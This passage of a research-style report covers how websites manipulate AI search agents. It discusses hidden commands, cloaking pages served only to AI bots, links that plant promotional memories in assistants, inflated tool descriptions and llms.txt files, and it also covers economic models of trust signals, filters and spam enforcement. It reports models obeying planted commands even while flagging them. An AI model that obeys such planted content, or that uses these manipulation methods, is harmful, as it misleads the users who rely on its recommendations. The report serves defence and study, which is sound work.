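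Small models were the most vulnerable, obeying in 8.0% of the plain-text runs. In six cases, a model pointed out the suspicious command and still followed it, so a warning in an answer doesn't guarantee that the model ignored the command. Because the experiment used summaries and many of the commands asked for nonsense, it doesn't show how often hidden text changes which website an agent recommends.

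### A different page for the agent

A site owner can also deceive an agent without hiding any text on the page, by sending it a different page from the one people see. Web spammers used this technique, called cloaking, on search engines' crawlers. Many AI bots identify themselves when they request a page, which makes cloaking easy. Linehan (2026), in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, a study for the SEO company Ahrefs, mentions a consultant who is testing a harmless version. He sends AI bots a summary of his test sites, with instructions for requesting more detail.

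A dishonest site can send the agent an ordinary-looking page with false claims that human visitors don't see, such as an invented audit or glowing reviews. The agent may trust the site more because of these claims, and it has no copy of the human page to compare. A user who follows the link to check won't find the claims and may think the model made them up. If the agent opens the page itself, the effect lasts for one answer. If a search engine's crawler received the false page, that page could stay in the index until the crawler returns.

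The obvious test for pages shown only to AI agents is to request the same page twice, once as an agent and once as an ordinary browser, and compare the results. Legitimate pages can also vary between visits or by the visitor's location, so a person or program has to judge whether the differences affect the site's claims.

It is unclear how often websites serve pages meant only for AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues could not detect pages aimed only at particular agents, because such a site could send Common Crawl's crawler a harmless version. In January 2026, they reopened the pages that had carried commands in their main content, and about a third of those commands were gone. The sites could have been hiding the commands from automated browsers, so they reloaded the pages in a visible browser window and checked them by hand before classing the missing commands as removed.

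### Links that plant a memory

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already typed in. Besides the summary request the visitor expects, the prompt may include an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that saves this instruction may treat it as the visitor's own preference in later conversations.

Microsoft (2026) calls this practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". For 60 days, its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, all meant to plant a promotional memory. The companies came from 14 industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. One prompt promoted a web address easily confused with a well-known site's. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that add such buttons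 to a website.

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the memory, or whether any later recommendation changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviours no longer occurred. The counts may understate how common the practice is, because a review of email traffic would miss buttons that people saw only on websites.

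Planted memory may get past a defence that stops hidden text. A developer can train a model to ignore commands in web pages, but the command to save the memory arrives as the user's own message, which the model is supposed to follow. Some assistants use saved memory when they write their searches, so the memory can affect an answer before the agent reads any website. If someone clicked a button that planted the memory months ago, the assistant's search for a password manager might already favour one company. Microsoft adds that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust strangers' comments there.

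The effect can last until the user deletes the memory. But it is easier to detect than hidden text, because many assistants let users view saved memories. Users can also hover over the button before clicking to see where the link leads. Microsoft advises companies to search their email for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted", although a manipulator could avoid those words.

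Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, although a model's explanation is weak evidence of its real reasons.

### Descriptions that sites write for machines

*Structured data* is labelled facts in a page's code, such as a product's price or average rating, written in a standard format that programs can read. An agent might take a labelled rating as a precise fact, but the site owner can type any number. A false rating would usually affect only one answer. An agent could compare the labels with the visible page, but that would not help if both were false.

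There is little evidence on how much agents use structured data. Google says that its AI search features don't require it, although it can help a page qualify for more detailed listings in ordinary search. Other agents receive structured data only if their tools keep the page's code. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,996 commands in structured data, so some site owners expect AI systems to read it. But they did not test whether a false rating there would change an agent's recommendation.

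An *llms.txt* file gives language models a short summary of a website and a list of its most important pages. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the format in 2024. A site owner could use the file to give agents a flattering first impression of the site. Anyone can inspect the file, because it usually sits at a predictable public address.

For now, few AI search systems seem to read these files. Google says that its search engine doesn't use them. Linehan examined traffic to 137,210 websites in May 2026 and found that 28% had an llms.txt file. That month, 97% of these files received no requests. The others received about 22,000 requests, of which 3.6% came from AI assistants and from bots that fetch pages for AI search. No AI bot requested the file from a site that didn't have one, which suggests that AI bots don't routinely check for it.

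The websites all used Ahrefs's analytics, so they are not typical of the web. A request also doesn't prove that a model used the file, so the figures, if anything, overstate how much AI systems rely on these files. Coding agents may be an exception. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requested the files more often than any AI search bot or assistant. Linehan quotes Google's John Mueller, who called the format a "temporary crutch" for coding tools that read software documentation.

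Most of the files also contain little manipulation. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 of them. About two-thirds came from templates, and the website builder Wix alone produced 41%. Only 102 contained promotional commands, such as an order always to recommend a product. An automated search flagged 10 files as severe prompt injections, but only four actually contained injections, and these were jokes or security tests. The search relied on known phrases, so it may have missed others.

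A file can also be wrong by accident. One listed Common Crawl's crawler as blocked, although the site's actual access rules let it in.

*Tool descriptions* are much harder for an agent to ignore. An agent reads them to learn what each available tool does and to decide which one to call. The tool's provider usually writes the description. Nestaas and colleagues changed the descriptions of news and flight-search tools for GPT-4 and Claude 3. The changes made a tool up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as a comparable rival, and in some cases raised its selection rate from 0% to over 90%.

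The effect can last as long as the agent can use the tool. Users seldom see why an agent chose a tool, so the developer has to read the tool descriptions and check them again when they change.

Websites may increasingly offer such tools themselves. Almost 45% of the llms.txt files mention the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to tools. Nearly all of these mentions come from a line Wix adds to direct agents to one of its services. An agent that follows this line would get its information from the service instead of the site's pages.

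### Commands and false statements

Some of the altered tool descriptions contained no command. Nestaas and colleagues found that ordinary praise made little difference, but wildly exaggerated claims about a tool or its rivals could change the agent's choice.

Developers can train a model to ignore commands in web pages, because an agent comparing password managers, for example, never needs to obey their websites. But the agent does need facts from them, such as prices and audit results, and a false statement looks the same as a true one. Nestaas and colleagues warned in 2024 that defences against prompt injection might therefore miss false claims. SearchGEO later supported this warning with its finding that forged evidence in plain view misled agents far more often than hidden commands did.

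The line between commands and statements of fact isn't always clear. The footnote on GitHub was worded as a statement about which source was reliable, but it was meant to control the answer. A planted memory starts as a command, but the assistant may store it as a fact about what the user trusts. A filter that looks only for commands could then miss it.

Hiding a false claim in invisible text can make it easier to detect, because an honest company has little reason to hide, for example, a report of a security audit. A manipulative site can remove this clue by displaying the claim openly. The agent then has to find out whether the audit took place.

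## Why honest and manipulated trust signals are hard to tell apart

If a password manager's website mentions a security audit, an agent could look for the auditor's report. But it can't check every claim on every page this way, so it has to treat most claims, and the other trust signals around them, as evidence in themselves. How useful that evidence is depends on how hard it is for honest and dishonest sites to produce. Economists worked out the basic theory half a century ago in work on job applicants.

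### What a signal has to cost

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what employers can learn from qualifications that applicants choose to acquire. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, but the employer can see only their level of education, *y*. Reaching that level takes *y* units of money and effort for the less productive workers and *y*/2 for the more productive ones.

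Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with an education of at least *y*\* and 1 to everyone else, so that reaching *y*\* raises a worker's pay by 1. Education separates the two groups if

*y*\*/2 < 1 < *y*\*

which means that *y*\* must lie between 1 and 2. If it is 1.5, the more productive workers pay 0.75 to gain 1, while the others would have to pay 1.5 and don't bother. The employer's belief about education then turns out to be right, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example.

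The same reasoning applies to a password manager's technical documentation. An honest company can describe a product that exists, while a fake one has to invent the details and keep them consistent. Suppose documentation of level *y* costs the honest company *y*/2 and the fake one *y*, and an agent's recommendation is worth 1 to each. An agent that demands a level of 1.5 will recommend only the honest product.

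Now suppose a language model can write the documentation for either company at a cost of *y*/20. At a level of 1.5, each pays 0.075 and both publish. Raising the standard doesn't help, because both companies will meet any level below 20 and neither will meet a higher one. When both companies make the same choice, which economists call *pooling*, the documentation no longer helps the agent tell them apart, so the agent has to rely on how common honest sites are.

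Generated text makes the fake company hard to tell from the honest one because it removes the difference in their costs. If the costs had fallen but stayed different, at *y*/20 for the fake company and *y*/40 for the honest one, a level of documentation between 20 and 40 would still separate them, although few products need that much.

Even a large difference in cost may not be enough, because a dishonest site can have more to gain. If a fake password manager can steal logins, a recommendation might be worth 3 to its owner and only 1 to an honest company. With the original costs, the agent would have to demand a signal level above 3 to deter the fake, but the honest company would not go beyond 2. A signal can separate the two only if the ratio of the fake's costs to the honest company's is greater than the ratio of their gains.

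Unlike most agents, Spence's employer eventually learns how productive its workers are and can correct its beliefs. An agent that recommends a password manager seldom learns what happened afterwards, so it may keep trusting a signal that is no longer reliable.

### What cheap text did to cover letters

Job applications have already changed in this way. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a large online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Those workers' letters matched the job posts more closely. After the platform introduced the tool, the correlation between this tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. The fall was immediate, and larger among experienced employers. Employers paid more attention to work histories instead.

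Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from Freelancer.com to estimate a model of the same market, then simulated what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often than in the market before language models. The simulation is a worst case, since Cui and colleagues found that the correlation only roughly halved.

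The people who hired on this platform quickly noticed that a well-written letter was no longer a useful signal. It is less clear that AI agents would notice. Language models have favoured nonexistent government agencies and unverified follower counts, and a model may keep doing so until its developer retrains it.

### How far the threshold has to rise

When trust signals become easier to produce, a developer could make the agent require stronger ones. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) shows how much stronger they need to be. Its opening example is the number of books in a household, which correlates with how well the children do at school. If a school selected pupils by this number, parents could fill the attic with unread books.

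In their model, the developer first publishes a rule, *f*, that labels every site either 1 (trusted) or −1 (not trusted). A site with features *x* then changes them to the *y* that maximises

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

where *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of the change. Moving from −1 to 1 is worth 2, so a site will change only if it can get accepted for less than 2.

Suppose an agent scores sites from 0 to 10 on their trust signals, and the sites that deserve trust are those that score above 6 without any manipulation. Each extra point costs a site α. If the agent trusts every site with a score of at least 6, any site that starts above 6 − 2/α will buy the points it lacks. To admit only the sites that started above 6, the developer has to move the threshold to

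*t* = 6 + 2/α

| Cost of one point (α) | Sites that get past a threshold of 6 | Threshold needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Those that start above 5 | 7 |
| 1 | Those that start above 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | Those that start above 2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | All of them | 14, which is off the scale |

Once raising a score by one point costs less than 0.5, no threshold on the scale can restore the original dividing line, and the developer has to find signals that cost more to raise.

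The developer doesn't need to know where the line between good and bad sites is. Hardt and colleagues' method takes a set of sites already labelled as good or bad, assumes that each will spend up to 2 to get accepted, and picks the threshold that gives the fewest mistakes. They prove that the result is close to the best possible when costs are *separable*. In the simplest case, this means that each set of features has its own cost, and a site that switches to another set spends only the difference. On review spam from a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when spammers manipulated their messages only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

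The spam example suggests that an agent should rely on features an attacker can't remove without defeating the attack. A spammer who removes the malware link from a message has no reason to send it. Similarly, the owner of a fake password manager can rewrite every page of the website but still has to offer the download.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticizes the model because separable costs make every change effortless in at least one direction. In reality, it takes work both to turn a shop's website into a medical journal's and to turn it back. Hardt and colleagues themselves show that, with more general costs, finding a nearly optimal rule can be too hard for any practical computer program.

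*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) questions the assumption that a site knows the rule exactly, and studies sites that must estimate it from examples. This is closer to AI search, where site owners can only watch which pages an agent cites. Keeping the rule secret may slow manipulators down, but Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Secrecy also leaves honest owners guessing about what to improve.

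### What honest sites pay

A threshold of 8 keeps out the sites that used to buy their way past 6, but it also rejects honest sites that score 7. They now have to buy a point too. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average of these costs the *social burden*:

burden = E[ min *c*(*x*, *y*) | the site is honest ]

The minimum is the lowest cost of a change that gets the site accepted, and E is the average over all honest sites. Suppose there are four honest sites, which score 6.5, 7, 7.5 and 9, and each added point costs 1. At a threshold of 6, all four are accepted without changes, so the burden is 0. At a threshold of 8, they need to spend 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, so the burden is 0.75.

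Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable under fairly broad assumptions about costs. Any rule that classifies strategic sites more accurately than the best rule designed without manipulation in mind also puts a higher burden on the honest ones. Similarly, in Spence's example, an employer can separate the workers with a *y*\* of 1.1 or 1.9, but the productive workers pay 0.55 in one case and 0.95 in the other, for the same wage. If only 20% of workers are less productive, an employer that ignored education would pay everyone the average, 1.8. The productive workers keep at most 1.5 after paying for their education, so they would be better off without the signal.

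Some spending on trust signals is useful in itself. In both models, a signal changes only how a site or worker looks, but a company that pays for a real audit may also find and fix a security flaw. Spending on longer documentation or a more confident tone has no such benefit.

Milli and colleagues recommend setting the threshold between the two extremes, according to how much harm mistakes would do, and perhaps raising it gradually, because people take time to learn how to beat a rule. They mention romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's recommendations. By this reasoning, an agent about to install software should be stricter than one choosing a restaurant.

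### Three pages, one author

An agent can look for agreement between sites instead of demanding more from each one. Agreement is strong evidence if the sources are independent, but an agent usually can't tell whether they are.

Suppose an agent starts out 20% confident that a new password manager is secure, or odds of 1 to 4. A typical review site recommends a secure product with probability 0.6 and an insecure one with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, one recommendation multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2 = 3. Three independent recommendations multiply them by 27, to 27 to 4, so the agent should be 87% confident. If one person wrote all three reviews, the second and third add no evidence, so the odds are 3 to 4 and the agent should be 43% confident.

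An agent that thinks both cases equally likely might be tempted to split the difference and settle on 65%. The right answer is about 50%:

(0.5 · 0.6³ + 0.5 · 0.6) / (0.5 · 0.2³ + 0.5 · 0.2) = 0.408/0.104 ≈ 3.9

The three recommendations multiply the odds by 3.9, to almost exactly 1 to 1. The resulting probability is lower than 65% because perfect agreement is a sign of a common author. Three independent reviewers would all recommend this product about 5% of the time, but a single author writing all three reviews would do so 28% of the time. After seeing three recommendations, the agent should therefore lower its probability that the reviews are independent from 50% to 15%.

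Beyond two reviews, each additional review that agrees lowers the confidence an agent can justify. If there is the same 50% chance that one person wrote them all, ten unanimous reviews justify only 43% confidence, which is less than three would, because ten independent reviewers would almost never all agree. To reach 80% confidence from three reviews, the agent would have to be about 97% sure beforehand that the reviewers were independent.

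Even these figures overstate the reviews' value as evidence if the seller wrote them all. An ordinary reviewer is more likely to praise a good product than a bad one, but a seller praises its own product whether it is good or bad.

| Who wrote the three reviews | Odds multiplied by | Confidence that the product is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent reviewers | 27 | 87% |
| One ordinary reviewer | 3 | 43% |
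| Either of these, with equal chance | 3.9 | 50% |
| The seller | 1 | 20% |
| Three independent reviewers or the seller, with equal chance | 1.2 | 23% |

The models in the false-agreement experiments often became more confident with each new outlet or rewording, as if the top row applied. The correct response depends almost entirely on who wrote the pages, and a manipulator can hide their authorship by using several domains and writing styles.

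### Why most warnings are false

An agent could also ignore pages that show signs of manipulation, but if planted pages are rare, most of the pages it ignores may be genuine. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pages are planted, and a filter catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the genuine pages. It would flag 18 planted pages and 49 genuine ones, so only 27% of its flags would be right.

The filter would look much better in a laboratory, where researchers usually include many more fakes.

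| Planted pages in every 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 300 | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

A test that puts three fake pages among ten results corresponds to the middle row. As manipulation gets rarer, a larger share of the filter's flags are false. The survey of Common Crawl found hidden commands on about 8 pages per million. At that rate, the same filter would correctly flag about 7 pages per million and wrongly flag about 50,000.

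A filter can still be useful even if most of the pages it flags are genuine. In the 2% example, only 2 of the 933 unflagged pages are planted, so an agent that uses only those pages is much safer than before. However, the filter removes 2.7 genuine pages for each planted one. That tradeoff is worthwhile when someone is choosing where to store their passwords and there are plenty of other sources, but not for an obscure question that only three pages answer.

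A second filter with the same error rates could recheck the 67 flagged pages. It would again flag about 16 of the planted pages but only 2 or 3 of the genuine ones, raising the share of correct flags to 87%. But this works only if the two filters make independent mistakes. Two language models that both tend to flag unfamiliar brands would make the same errors.

### When honest companies attack too

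Competition can push honest companies into manipulation, which makes signs of manipulation less useful as evidence about a product. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models two rival sites that sell equally good products and repeatedly decide whether to attack an AI search system.

In each round, the two sites compete for a market worth 1. An attack costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If no attack succeeds, the sites share the market equally. If only one succeeds, the attacker takes the whole market. If both succeed, the sites share a market that has shrunk to β, because users get worse answers. Hu bases this last assumption on Nestaas and colleagues' finding that everyone lost when all sellers attacked. The same thing happened when the rivals were tools that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could choose between.

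With *p* = 0.6, *c* = 0.04 and β = 0.4, one site's average earnings per round are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Site holds back | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Site attacks | 0.76 | 0.35 |

Whatever the rival does, attacking pays better in a single round. In repeated rounds, though, the rival can retaliate. Suppose each site holds back until the other attacks, and then attacks forever. A site that breaks the truce gains 0.26 once and loses 0.15 in every later round. Whether this is worthwhile depends on δ, the value today of earning 1 in the next round. The truce holds if

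δ ≥ (*p* − 2*c*) / (*p* − β*p*² + *p*²)

which is 0.64 here. If an attack costs 0.10, the threshold falls to 0.49, and if it costs 0.01, the threshold rises to 0.71. Cheap attacks therefore make a truce harder to keep.

Hu roughly estimates *c* at 0.00015 to 0.45, based on attacks that cost $15 to $450 and searches that bring in $1,000 to $100,000 in profit per round. The planted posts bought for $14 would put *c* near the low end of that range for all but the least valuable searches.

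In the model, a partly successful defence can start a conflict. Suppose δ is 0.6 and the other values stay the same. When attacks succeed 90% of the time, the truce holds because both sites know how badly an all-out conflict would damage the market. If the search company improves its defences and cuts the success rate to 60%, the truce breaks, because attacks still succeed often enough to be tempting and the resulting conflict is less destructive. A site gains by attacking whenever the success rate is between about 26% and 85%, so the company has to push the rate below about 26% to restore the truce.

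If attackers can choose how strong an attack to make, a loose cap on their success rate may have no effect. Here their best choice is a success rate of 56%, so a defence that caps it at 70% doesn't change what they do. Hu calls such cases futile defence regions. Where weak attacks cost almost nothing, even a cap close to zero may not stop them. Hu suggests penalties that apply whether or not an attack succeeds, because such penalties raise *c*.

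Truces are probably rarer in practice than the model implies. Hu assumes that each site sees whether the other attacked, but acknowledges that real companies see only rankings and citations, which makes retaliation harder. A truce also requires the rivals to be about equally strong. If one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 30%, Hu's formulas give the stronger site 0.56 per round in a permanent conflict and 0.50 in peace, so the threat of retaliation won't stop it. The owner of a fake password manager who expects to abandon the site within weeks also has little reason to care about later rounds.

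The model assumes the two products are equally good, so it can't show what happens when a bad product displaces a better one, which matters a great deal to users. Hu also suggests designing search systems so that simultaneous attacks do more damage to their output. This would deter attackers, but users would get worse results whenever attacks did coincide.

If a truce between companies breaks down and they all manipulate agents, signs of manipulation are little help in deciding which product to avoid. The planted-memory links that Microsoft found came from real businesses, including one that sold security products. An agent that rejected every company caught manipulating might reject a good password manager along with the fake one.

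### Signals that stay expensive

The best reply to these arguments is that some signals are still hard to fake. Generated text can't give a company ten years of satisfied customers, an owner a court can reach, or a favourable report on an independent laboratory's own website. If agents relied on these signals, they might again be able to tell honest sites from dishonest ones.

Websites and accounts can be bought, so even a long history, which seems the hardest thing to fake, may not belong to the current owner. Expired domains are traded, and the seller in the $14 purchase relied on older accounts. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can change, from *indices*, such as age, which they can't, but someone who buys an old website acquires its age too. A bought history costs an honest buyer as much as a dishonest one, so it doesn't show which one is honest. Ten years under the same owner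 is better evidence, because a company that steals passwords is unlikely to keep a clean record for that long. To use that evidence, the agent has to check who has owned the site, which is harder than checking the domain's age.

Legal identity works as a trust signal because dishonest owners risk punishment. Suppose registering a company costs 0.1, a recommendation is worth 1, and a dishonest owner faces a 50% chance of a penalty of 4. Registering then costs the honest owner 0.1 and the dishonest one an expected 2.1, so only the honest owner will register. If the dishonest owner registers in a country where the chance of a penalty is only 5%, the expected cost falls to 0.3 and both will register.

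Independent testing separates secure products from insecure ones only if the test is strict enough. Suppose each attempt costs 0.5, and a company can try until it passes. If a secure product passes 95% of the time and an insecure one 20%, their makers pay 0.53 and 2.5 on average, and only the maker of the secure product finds a recommendation worth the cost. If a careless laboratory passes insecure products 60% of the time, their makers pay only 0.83 on average and also apply. Lax testing may have contributed to the problems with the privacy seals that Edelman studied.

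Agents don't yet require such signals. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) describes a researcher who invented a deodorant brand, with no customers or test results, and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products.

### The cost to new and small sites

If agents insisted on expensive signals, many honest sites would fail to provide them. In the testing example, a secure product's maker pays 0.53 on average. That is worthwhile for a company that gains 1 from a recommendation, but not for a small one that gains 0.3. The agent would then treat the small company's product like a fake, even if it were just as secure.

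Milli and colleagues show that raising a threshold widens this kind of gap. Suppose small sites have the same natural scores as large ones but pay κ times as much to raise them. The difference between the two burdens is then

gap = (κ − 1) · burden on large sites

If four small honest sites have the same scores as before (6.5, 7, 7.5 and 9) but each extra point costs them 2 instead of 1, reaching a threshold of 8 costs them 3, 2, 1 and 0. The average burden doubles from 0.75 to 1.5, and the first two sites give up because acceptance is worth only 2 on Hardt and colleagues' scale.

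New sites may also start with lower scores, however honest they are. Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern in 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Assuming each extra point takes the same effort to gain, every increase in a lender's threshold widened the gap in how much effort the two groups needed to qualify. One possible reason for such gaps is that the same feature can have two explanations. A grammatical mistake in a job application may come from a careless applicant or from a careful one writing in a second language. A password manager may have no reviews because it is fake or because it came out last month.

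A filter's average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose 100 of the 980 genuine pages in the base-rate example belong to new sites, and the filter wrongly flags 20% of these but only 3.3% of the rest. The overall rate is still 5%, but new sites get about 40% of the false flags while making up only a tenth of the genuine pages. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 may have made this kind of error when it rejected OpenClaw, a real agent framework.

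History is the hardest requirement for a new site to meet, because it can't honestly buy ten years of customers. It needs recommendations to attract customers, and it needs customers to build a history, so an agent that recommends only sites with a long history may prevent new ones from building theirs. The employers who turned to work histories when cover letters lost their value probably created the same problem for people seeking their first job on the platform.

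Newcomers do better with signals that take little effort to provide and would harm them only if their claims were false. For example, an honest password manager can easily publish its source code, while one that steals logins would be publishing evidence of the theft. This protects users only if someone reads the code and checks that the download was built from it.

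## Filters, cross-checks and spam rules

A planted page can harm someone only after a search company indexes it, an agent picks it from the results and trusts it, and the agent or its user pays for or installs something. Defenders can act at each of these stages. Regulators usually act after the page has misled somebody.

### What Google's policy forbids

Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems "into featuring content prominently", and since 15 May 2026 its examples have included attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search. Until March 2025, the definition covered "web content" designed to deceive users or to rank highly, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Goes After Spam Practices vs Spam Content* (2025). Google then replaced "web content" with "techniques", a word that can cover publishing one harmless-looking review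 on twelve domains.

The May change introduced no new rules, as PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) points out. Ticong's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* (2026) reports that Google says it only clarified what it already enforced. If so, a site that manipulated Google's AI answers before May was already breaking the rules.

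The policy covers some kinds of manipulation much better than others.

| Manipulation | What Google's policy says | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Bans text placed solely to manipulate search engines | Allows tabs and menus that open with a click, so hiding alone proves nothing |
| A different page for machines | Bans showing users and search engines different content to mislead | May not cover a page sent only to another company's agent |
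| Several sites backing one false claim | Bans using multiple sites to hide mass production, and acts against false information about a business | A few well-written pages don't look mass-produced |
| A planted forum comment | Treats it as user-generated spam | The forum usually has to find it |
| A list that ranks its own publisher first | Doesn't mention it | Google can still act under the general definition |
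| A planted memory in an assistant | Doesn't mention it | The memory never passes through the search index |

In October 2026, Google widened its advice to platforms on preventing spam by their users. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* that the advice now specifically includes tools that let people publish shared pages, generated content or web apps. A page made with such a tool may sit on a well-known company's domain, so it can benefit from that domain's reputation, as a forum comment can.

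### What enforcement has achieved

Google looks for spam mainly with automated systems, including one called SpamBrain. Its staff can also review a site and impose a *manual action*, a penalty on all or part of it. When Google makes a notable improvement to the automated systems, it announces a spam update. There were four between March and September 2026, at intervals of 92, 55 and then 37 days.

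Google's statements don't suggest that the June update was a crackdown on manipulated AI answers, although it was the first update after the May clarification. It ran from 24 to 26 June, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Finishes Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update* (2026), and Google called it "a normal spam update". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026) adds that it did not target link spam or site reputation abuse, two of the main ways to benefit from another site's reputation.

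Google doesn't publish how many manipulative pages an update removes. The September update took two weeks, and Google would not say what share of searches it affected, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026). Most of the evidence therefore comes from consultants who track how sites move in search results.

GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026) describes four unnamed sites that lost heavily in Google's search results after the update. The first covered a subject that can affect people's health or money, and combined pages generated from templates with AI-written text. It stopped ranking for more than 200,000 searches. The second had copied its product listings from Amazon and stopped ranking for over 14,000 searches. The third had 1.5 million pages in the index, about 85% of them from templates, and its losses extended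 to the sections written by real users. The fourth had more than 250,000 pages and sent visitors who clicked on its links to even riskier sites.

GSQi says that a site with these losses can also drop out of Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, and out of ChatGPT's answers when ChatGPT draws on Google's results. But the consultant chose these sites because of their losses, and he inferred the causes from their pages and from AI-text detectors. All four had published enormous amounts of content. The SearchGEO experiment used at most three fake sources at a time, and these cases don't suggest that a spam update would catch them.

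A similar pattern followed Google's November 2026 core update, a broad change to ranking that can lower a site even if it has broken no rules. The search consultant Lily Ray published a chart of six sites where whole folders of templated pages fell quickly while the main product pages held up. Search Engine Journal's *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete* (2026) reports that she saw similar drops in how often Google's AI answers cited those folders.

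Self-published "best of" lists are a better test of enforcement against attempts to influence AI recommendations, because outsiders can count them. Peec AI, a company that tracks brands in AI answers, found that lists that rank their own publisher first made up about a tenth of citations before the May clarification. That share was stable over 12 weeks. ChatGPT cited them much less (3.6%) than Google's AI Mode (10.3%) or Perplexity (10.4%).

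For *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* (2026), Ray then checked 100 searches for business products on three dates between April and June. When Google's AI answers cited a list that ranked its own publisher, they left that publisher out of the recommendation about 69% of the time, often recommending competitors named in the list instead. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that by October the figure was 83% and citations of such lists had fallen by 38%.

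Ray concludes that these lists may now hurt the companies that publish them. Her figures can't establish this, because they don't show how often Google would have recommended the same companies without the lists. In *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (2026), Rijo reports a comparison from Scrunch, another tracking company. In Scrunch's data, AI answers mentioned a brand 39% of the time when they cited its own list and 19% otherwise, and recommendations of self-ranked brands rose from 4% to 7%. A brand recommended 7% of the time is left out 93% of the time, more than the 83% in Ray's figures, but it would still be better off than at 4%.

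Scrunch's comparison also has a weakness, since a system is more likely to cite a company's list when the question already suits that company. *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion* (Rijo, 2026) reports that median search traffic to companies' own lists has risen since Google demoted some of them, which doesn't suggest that the lists have stopped working either. Ray, Peec AI and Scrunch all earn money from advising or tracking brands. Google may well have become more suspicious of self-ranking lists, but we can't tell whether its spam rules caused the change.

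Google may also have increased its use of manual actions, which are penalties imposed by people. Some consultants reported more of them in the weeks before 8 October (Schwartz, 2026, *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?*). Google has given no figures.

### Lists, scores and verified names

Even if a page stays in the index, the agent still has to select it. The developer can restrict the agent to approved sites, supply a credibility score with each result, or check who runs a site, but none of these checks establishes that a claim is true.

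| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Allow list | Somebody approved the site | Whether this page, or a stranger's comment on it, is honest |
| Credibility score | The site did well on a rater's criteria | Whether this claim is true, and how to treat unrated sites |
| Domain certificate | The connection reaches whoever controls the web address | Who that is |
| Company certificate | A registered company controls the address | Whether it is honest, or the company the user has in mind |

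An allow list is the strictest of these. It suits medical questions, where a few dozen institutions cover most of what people ask, but is much less suited to finding new software, because it can't include sites created after it was written. Developers also have to keep checking the list, because the owner of an approved site can sell it or rent out a section.

A credibility score lets an agent use unfamiliar sites more cautiously without excluding them. The simplest method is to drop every result below a chosen score. The developer can instead show the model the scores and tell it to weigh them, but this depends on the model following the instruction. Schuster and colleagues found that prompting models to consider credibility only partly countered the effect of repetition.

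Credible sources also don't guarantee an accurate answer. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 Google searches in March and April 2026 and examined the AI Overviews that appeared. The cited sites had higher average credibility scores than the ordinary first-page results, and the overviews relied less on user-generated content (WashU, 2026). But when the researchers compared 98,020 claims with the pages cited for them, about 11% lacked support or contradicted the source. The AI system introduced these errors, so they add to any errors on the pages themselves. If 95% of the statements on credible pages were true and the system reported 89% of them faithfully, the user would get a true and faithful statement about 85% of the time.

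Another check is to verify who runs a site. A browser's padlock depends on a certificate, and the ordinary kind shows only that the site's operator controls the web address. The owner of a fake password manager can get one for free in minutes. A stricter kind, called extended validation, requires the issuer to confirm that a legally registered company runs the site. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and got an extended validation certificate in its name. The payments company Stripe is a different business, registered in Delaware. Everything in Carroll's certificate was true, but a user could easily have mistaken his site for the payments company's.

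Identity is still worth checking, because a named company can be sued and can lose its reputation. Verifying the name also prevents simple impersonation if the agent already knows which company the user wants, but it doesn't reveal whether a real company is lying about its product.

### Asking each source separately

If planted pages get through selection, the agent reads them together with the genuine ones, so the pages in a citation chain, for example, can reinforce each other. *Isolate-then-aggregate* methods prevent this by having the model answer from each source alone, then combining the answers.

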